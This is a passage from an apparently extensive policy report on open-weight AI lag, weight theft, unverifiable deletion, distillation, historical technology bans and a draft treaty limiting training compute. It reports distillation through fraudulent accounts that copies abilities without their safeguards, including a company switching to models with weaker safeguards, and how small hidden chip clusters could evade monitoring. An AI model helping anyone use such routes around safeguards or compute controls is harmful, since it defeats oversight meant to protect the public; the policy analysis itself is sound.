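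Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does the same for cybersecurity alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score.

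| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Part of the disagreement is about when to stop counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka counts up to the present, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag therefore looks shorter just after a major open-weight release than just before one.

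The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on eight private ones. One possible explanation is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on questions they have seen. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The science questions may also have been too easy by then to separate the two models.

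Estimates of how far an open-weight model lags behind a closed one can differ widely, even for the same pair of models. By Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, counting from the release of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* uses different benchmarks and finds that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a lag of about seven months.

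A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI reported corresponded to eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

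Measurements differ on whether the lag between private models and freely downloadable ones is shrinking, but it is at most ten months in all of them. A company that keeps its weights private should therefore expect a similar model to be free to download within a year.

### The case for publishing weights

AISI's study measuring the danger of publishing weights also lists several benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending its records to an outside company. Users can adapt the model to an unusual task and rely on it long term, because no company can change it or take it away. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own.

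The privacy argument for downloadable weights is stronger than it may sound. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Kimi. Some of those requests contained other companies' internal code and working passwords. A customer who downloaded Kimi's weights and ran them privately would have avoided this.

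If a few companies hold all the capable models, their leaders have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see as a route to seizing power. Publishing weights makes that exclusivity harder to keep, but companies can still keep exclusive access to models they never release.

Open-weight models are useful for defence too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defences.

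The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that warnings about open weights had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached about the level of Mythos Preview, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much harm. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and concedes that "fine" undersells the disruption. Lambert's best point is that a working attack is only one step towards harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped. To use one, a criminal would still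 have to get people to visit a malicious website.

A month or two is a short time to judge, and victims often discover break-ins late. Lambert's evidence also covers only cybersecurity, where owners can repair a flaw after the first attack. A few months without reported harm would be much less reassuring if a future open-weight model could help someone make a pandemic virus. The benefits of open weights are therefore a good reason to publish most models, but not all.

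### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

In 2024, researchers at RAND set out five levels of security against the theft of model weights. The first should stop amateurs, the third organised criminals, and the fifth the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them. The researchers expected the fifth level to take years of further work.

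Developers have improved their security since then, but the strongest attackers remain a problem. The standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 covered attacks by criminal groups, but not sophisticated attacks by states that specifically target the company. In November 2026, Anthropic said one reason for its six-week delay was to make weights harder to steal, which suggests it still wasn't satisfied with its security.

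A model can also spread through people who have permission to use it. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a limited group has the weights, but that they would find it extremely difficult to check that nobody had made another copy.

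Thieves often have reasons not to share a stolen model. An intelligence service, for example, would probably not publish one, because its rivals would then have it too. Theft may therefore spread a model to fewer people than publication does, but they would include some of the people most able to misuse it.

Joy argued that biological weapons can't be stolen if nobody develops them, and the same is true of dangerous AI models. A developer that trains such a model and locks it away has to protect it from every capable thief for as long as it remains dangerous.

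### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A developer that regrets training a model can delete it, but Barnett argues that the developer may be unable to prove this to anyone else. Inspectors who confirm that a particular drive is empty still can't rule out a copy on another drive.

Ordinary training makes this worse because it produces many copies. Developers usually spread copies of the weights across different chips and save the model at regular intervals in case something goes wrong. Tamper-proof records of the training would not necessarily reveal every copy. The developer itself might want to keep one, and its staff could do so much more easily than an outside thief. Surveillance that starts after training also can't rule out copies made earlier.

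Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than rely on deleting them later. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the chips that could run it, including small clusters. This conclusion doesn't depend on thinking that a halt to AI development is wise, because two governments that wanted only to retire one model would also struggle to verify its deletion.

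A hidden copy of the model is useless without chips to run it on. It also becomes outdated as newer models improve, but it can still be dangerous.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model without copying its weights. Developers often use it legitimately on their own models. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through networks of fraudulent accounts, and gives figures for five of them.

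| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations of the reseller's customers.

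Copying abilities this way costs much less than inventing them. At the current list price of Opus 5.5, the output from Alibaba's exchanges would cost about $3 million if each produced 1,000 tokens, and about $30 million if each produced 10,000. If a company used stolen API keys, someone else would pay part of the bill, but the company would still need the compute to train its own model.

The figures come from a competitor, and they count exchanges but don't measure how much the resulting models improved. Moonshot had already denied that Kimi K3's progress came from copying. The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports the company's reply that the gains came mainly from its own model design. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved Kimi again after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. This is good evidence that Moonshot can do more than copy, though answers it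 collected by July could still have helped train the model it launched in October.

According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

The most important difference for misuse is that the copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity from a stronger model's answers, even when those answers hardly mention either subject, because it picks up the stronger model's general reasoning. A filter that blocks only dangerous questions would therefore not prevent this. Once the new model exists, closing the accounts that supplied the answers doesn't remove what it has learned.

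Stronger safeguards can still make a model's abilities harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers on cybersecurity from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A single careful developer could protect its own model in this way, but it could not stop others from copying the same ability from less protected models.

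Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Keeping a model from the public therefore seems to protect it from distillation. But the model's abilities did not stay rare for long, since Z.ai published a model with a similar ability to build attacks about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

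## What bans on other dangerous technologies achieved

Nobody can gather up the copies of a dangerous AI model once they have spread, so a ban would have to stop people from training it. Governments and scientists have tried to stop several other technologies, with very mixed results. The answers to five questions explain much of the difference:

- Can outsiders see a violation?
- Does the technology need a scarce input that governments can control?
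- Can people copy the finished thing?
- How much legitimate benefit does the ban sacrifice?
- How few violators are enough for a disaster?

A ban that doesn't prevent an activity may still delay it, or it may only move the activity to another country or drive it into hiding.

### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten states that have ever built them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

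The main ban is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to build any. In return, those members got access to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the 23 years before the treaty, six states built nuclear weapons, or about one every four years (counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them). In the 58 years since, four more have done so, or about one every 15 years. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea joined but violated the treaty and then withdrew.

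The treaty does not account for all of the slowdown. The states most eager and able to build the bomb did so first, so the rate would probably have fallen anyway. The United States also protected West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Kennedy's figure was a warning, and nobody knows how many states would have built the bomb without a treaty.

Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, in which three young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. They described the tests they wanted to run, and experienced designers told them the probable results. After about two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

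But the physicists only had to produce a design. To build the weapon, they would also have needed fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Producing it takes special equipment, a large plant and years of work, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies something to count or look for.

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how far a supplier could get around this obstacle. In the 1970s he took designs for enrichment equipment from his employer in the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also obtained a weapon design. When Western agencies intercepted a shipment of parts in 2003, Libya gave up its programme without having enriched any significant amount of uranium. Iran and North Korea had many more capable engineers and got much further. A human-level AI system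 could provide engineering help, so a future buyer in Libya's position might make better use of what it bought.

Inspectors have also missed violations. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites, and outsiders learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then agreed to give inspectors wider powers. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

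Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries from 1953, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced much of today's system of controls. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The ban therefore probably prevented some nuclear programmes and delayed others, and it drove a few into hiding. Four new nuclear powers in 58 years is a good result only because each additional one makes a catastrophe more likely, not certain.

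### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls its violation notorious. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

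In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but even this did not conclusively expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme in detail. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, two decades after the convention opened for signature.

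Biological weapons are hard to police because making them requires no scarce input like fissile material. Many dangerous organisms occur in nature, a small sample can multiply, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose companies' secrets without catching determined cheats.

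States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The convention may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes, and no country openly has one today. But the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret after signing.

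The convention also requires its members to prevent biological weapons on their own territory, but the Japanese authorities did not stop Aum Shinrikyo. In 1993, the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but it took years for anyone to identify the anthrax. Nobody fell ill, because the cult had used a harmless strain. Its later attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

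Aum's own mistakes protected the public from its biological weapons, and the law did very little. Such mistakes offer less protection as good advice becomes easier to get. So although the case is decent evidence of what a rich and determined group could do in 1993, it is poor evidence of what a similar group could do with a model that catches the group's mistakes.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, which the biological convention lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declared sites and visits ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, but *Verifying International Agreements on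 AI* reports that none has taken place.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy within about a year. But Syria had not given up everything. International investigators later concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is particularly hard to control because countries need it to purify drinking water.

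Detecting a violation achieves little if no one is willing and able to punish it. Investigators established who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield the Syrian government. In 2021, the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

The Chemical Weapons Convention still did a lot of good. It got rid of the large Cold War arsenals, and in Syria it removed most of the government's stockpile, though the government hid the rest. Removing most of a stockpile is worthwhile because each tonne of chemical weapons can be used only once. Destroying 99 of 100 copies of an AI model would achieve much less, because the owner of the last copy could make another 99.

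### Research that scientists agreed to stop

In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules. According to ORF Middle East, the conference's guidelines influenced American regulation and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

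There is no record of anyone breaking the pause, but it lasted only about seven months, and the field was small, with most researchers dependent on public grants. The pause delayed the experiments but was never meant to prevent them. The American authorities relaxed the rules as work continued without a disaster. A permanent ban would have sacrificed a great deal, including the bacteria that have produced human insulin since the late 1970s.

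Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned attempts to produce a cloned baby, and nobody has proved that one exists. Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in January 2018, so the method can work in primates. But cloning often fails and can produce sick animals, and most people who want a child have better options. The bans probably helped prevent human cloning, but few people were eager to do it.

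In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines prohibited such work, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The authorities found out because He Jiankui told the world. Several foreign scientists had known about the project, and some had objected to him privately, but none had stopped it. The work took a small team and an ordinary fertility clinic, so inspectors would have had little to look for. The direct risk was limited to three children. A ban that depended on violators publicizing their work would not catch someone secretly training a model for fraud.

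### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every country eventually joined. The agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch. Companies could also develop substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigeration.

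Global production of CFCs was supposed to end by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that one of them, CFC-11, had been disappearing from the air more slowly than expected since 2012. Someone was apparently releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. Journalists and campaigners found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and in 2019 researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

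The ban on CFC-11 is probably the most successful of these bans, even though violators hid for several years. Their extra emissions were only about 4% of what the world had released each year at the peak in the 1980s. The ozone layer could withstand that for a while, so the monitors had time to find the source. It also helped them greatly that CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secretly trained AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

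Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that far more money is at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the companies that would lose from a ban on AI are clearly far richer than the CFC makers were.

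### Mirror life

The current effort to stop mirror life is unusual because the technology does not exist yet. Many biological molecules could have either of two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals, crops and the wild.

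Until recently, governments funded research towards mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work towards mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked on creating mirror life, argued in *Science* that nobody should create it unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

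Several American funders have since refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. But as of February 2026, the major scientific bodies had not imposed one. The UK's main public funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed because he thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is drafting recommendations for governments, according to the Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

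It is harder to decide where else to draw the line. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, would make these molecules easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a living mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists consider making one a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, favours clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global rules (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). Kurzweil proposed something similar for nanotechnology.

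The size of the danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is weaker. Fady's organisation has proposed experiments that would test this without bringing anyone closer to creating mirror life.

A ban on mirror life would be almost as hard to enforce as a ban on biological weapons, because mirror life would copy itself and one release could be enough for a catastrophe. A ban is still realistic because people would give up so little. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying scientific curiosity, and expects that chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicines without mirror bacteria.

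The effort to stop mirror life has so far discouraged research, but it can't yet be credited with preventing mirror life, because nobody could have created it by now anyway. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no research group known to be trying to create mirror organisms. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed that mirror life did not exist and said it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March that progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and put it within reach of more people.

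### Technologies that people abandoned

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collects examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often for reasons unrelated to a ban. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Some projects ended because of cost or political infighting, and a few because of real concern about the risks.

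Maas warns that such cases are easily overlooked. Weapons that are used become famous, but the only records of a weapon that nobody built may be in an archive. People who do hear of an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked. As a result, restraint in developing technology can look rarer than it was.

Some bans can also look more successful than they are, because secret violations leave few traces. The Biological Weapons Convention would have looked much more successful in 1985 than it does now. Some abandoned projects were also just bad ideas. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it is hard to see what military use it would have had.

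More relevant evidence would come from technologies that people had strong reasons to want. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three studies by Jeffrey Heninger:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
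- Nuclear power has faced outright bans in some countries and costly rules in others. American safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethical objections kept researchers from running one until several vaccines already had approval.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. Scientists have the most influence early, when a field is small. Regulators tend towards caution because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restricting the use of a technology also slows its development. When countries stopped building nuclear plants, for example, engineers stopped learning how to build them more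 cheaply.

A taboo can break quickly, though. After the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Norms can also differ greatly between countries, as with nuclear power, which France relies on and Italy banned.

The greatest weakness of these studies, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it isn't clear who had an incentive to pursue the technologies. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. An AI company, by contrast, can sell its model directly to customers. Three cases are also a small sample. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapons as plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated.

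*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity is good at impeding technology. It cites restrictions on uranium enrichment, new medicines, housing and hairdressing, which requires a licence in every American state. These examples refute the idea that technology is unstoppable. But people can occasionally break most of these rules without serious harm; an unlicensed hairdresser, for example, endangers hardly anyone. Uranium enrichment is the better comparison, and four more states acquired nuclear weapons despite the restrictions on it.

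### How AI compares

The table compares these cases with two stages of AI, training a frontier model and running a copy of its weights.

| Case | Can outsiders see a violation? | Is there a scarce input? | Can people copy it? | Benefit given up | Violators needed for a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Yes, fissile material | Only the design | Small, since nuclear power is allowed | A few; each adds risk |
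| Biological weapons | Rarely | No | Yes | Small | One, if the disease spreads |
| Chemical weapons | Often | Partly | Only the recipe | Small | Depends on the quantity |
| Recombinant DNA | Rarely | Skill, at first | Yes | Large, if permanent | Unknown at the time |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Rarely | Skill | Only the method | Some | Many |
| CFCs | Yes, in the air | Partly; few large producers | Only the recipe | Small, given substitutes | Many |
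| Mirror life | Rarely | Skill, for now | Yes | Small | One |
| Training a frontier model | Often, if the site is large | Yes, chips | Only the method | Very large | One or many, depending on the ability |
| Running copied weights | Rarely | A few chips | Yes | Very large | One or many, depending on the ability |

Training most resembles making fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that advanced chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the key component of all AI chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies usually announce such sites.

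The comparison with nuclear technology is limited because AI development is harder to detect. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Inspectors who find a data centre also have to work out what it is doing. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear plant is obvious.

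The amount of the scarce input needed also changes much faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs about as much fissile material today as it did decades ago, although the equipment to produce it has become smaller and easier to hide. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Developers would eventually be able to train such a model without a large data centre, so a ban that covered only large data centres would need tightening every year, unlike the nuclear treaty.

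Once a model's weights exist, AI becomes more like a biological weapon, because anyone with a sample can make more, the copies are easy to hide, and legitimate users need the same equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that copying weights faces no physical limit comparable to those on fissile material. Unlike a virus, a copied model needs chips to run, so governments could still limit how many copies a thief runs at once.

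Encryption software is another close match. In the early 1990s, the United States restricted its export as if it were a weapon. The encryption program PGP appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Its supporters later printed the code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. The government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. Vermeer finds that non-physical things like these are far harder to govern than physical ones, and advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI. He thinks nuclear-style controls could suit dangerous AI that requires substantial resources and physical equipment, while rules like those for genetic engineering might suit dangerous AI that is widely accessible.

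The main difference between AI and these technologies is how much people would have to give up under a ban. Nuclear power could continue under the nuclear treaty, and refrigerators worked without CFCs. But general AI models are dual-use, so banning a dangerous model would also mean losing its benefits. Governments could allow weaker or more specialised models, but these would not be full substitutes. Scher adds that mainly private companies develop AI, and that people do not yet see it as dangerous in the way they see nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Maas thinks earlier restraint often depended on a long wait before any profit, a single institution in control, or public aversion, and finds these conditions weak or absent for AI.

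How much a partial ban achieves depends on how the harm grows with the number of builders. Suppose a ban on some dangerous model cuts that number from 25 to 10, roughly the difference between Kennedy's highest figure for nuclear-armed states and the actual number. If each builder adds the same amount of harm, as each seller of a fraud tool might, the ban prevents 60% of the harm. But if one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, the ban may only delay it. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, where two plants produce about twice the waste of one. It warns that if one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, norms and rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

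The timing of a ban matters more for AI than it did for the bomb. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, and it could still help because every new bomb needed its own fissile material. A copied AI model needs no new training, so a ban on training would have to take effect before anyone had built a dangerous model.

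## What a worldwide ban on building would require

The most detailed plan for a ban on training dangerous AI is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, November 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people by enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers mainly fear losing control of such a system, but they argue that a halt would also reduce misuse.

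A pause by fewer countries would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a developer can use in training, and how many chips anyone can keep together without registering them.

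| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty, with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
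| Keeping chips together that exceed 16 H100s in speed or memory | The owner must register them and admit inspectors |

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty's upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. People could still use existing models.

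The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take too long to be practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

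Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them over the internet. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

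Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips are doing. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so connecting them with slow cables would allow inference and prevent most large-scale training. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

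A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and it could act only if every member agreed. A technical body would set the detailed rules. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Countries that did not join the ban could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment.

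The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of several years of success in making AI behave as intended, and agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. Because the council must be unanimous, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place on its own.

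### Finding hidden chips

The treaty requires registration of clusters far smaller than anyone can reliably find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A hidden site of 1,000 H100 chips, running at half speed, would reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days. One with 10,000 would take less than four months to reach 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. The treaty therefore depends on finding sites near the smallest size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can detect.

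Satellites and electricity records would help find the largest sites. For smaller ones, police could search sales records and interview people who build data centres, though smuggled chips leave fewer records. Barnett also warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let the ban cover the chips in their military data centres.

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed unanimously, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, which is a serious weakness because they are the two countries most able to cheat. A refusal would at least be suspicious. The treaty also lets the two governments keep spying on each other, forbids them to hide activity from each other's satellites, and offers asylum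 to whistleblowers and their families.

### Limits on research

A limit on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The treaty therefore restricts research into better general training methods, training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

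Forbidden research is harder to check for than forbidden data centres, because some of it needs little more than a few people and a small computer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help and sorts them into four groups.

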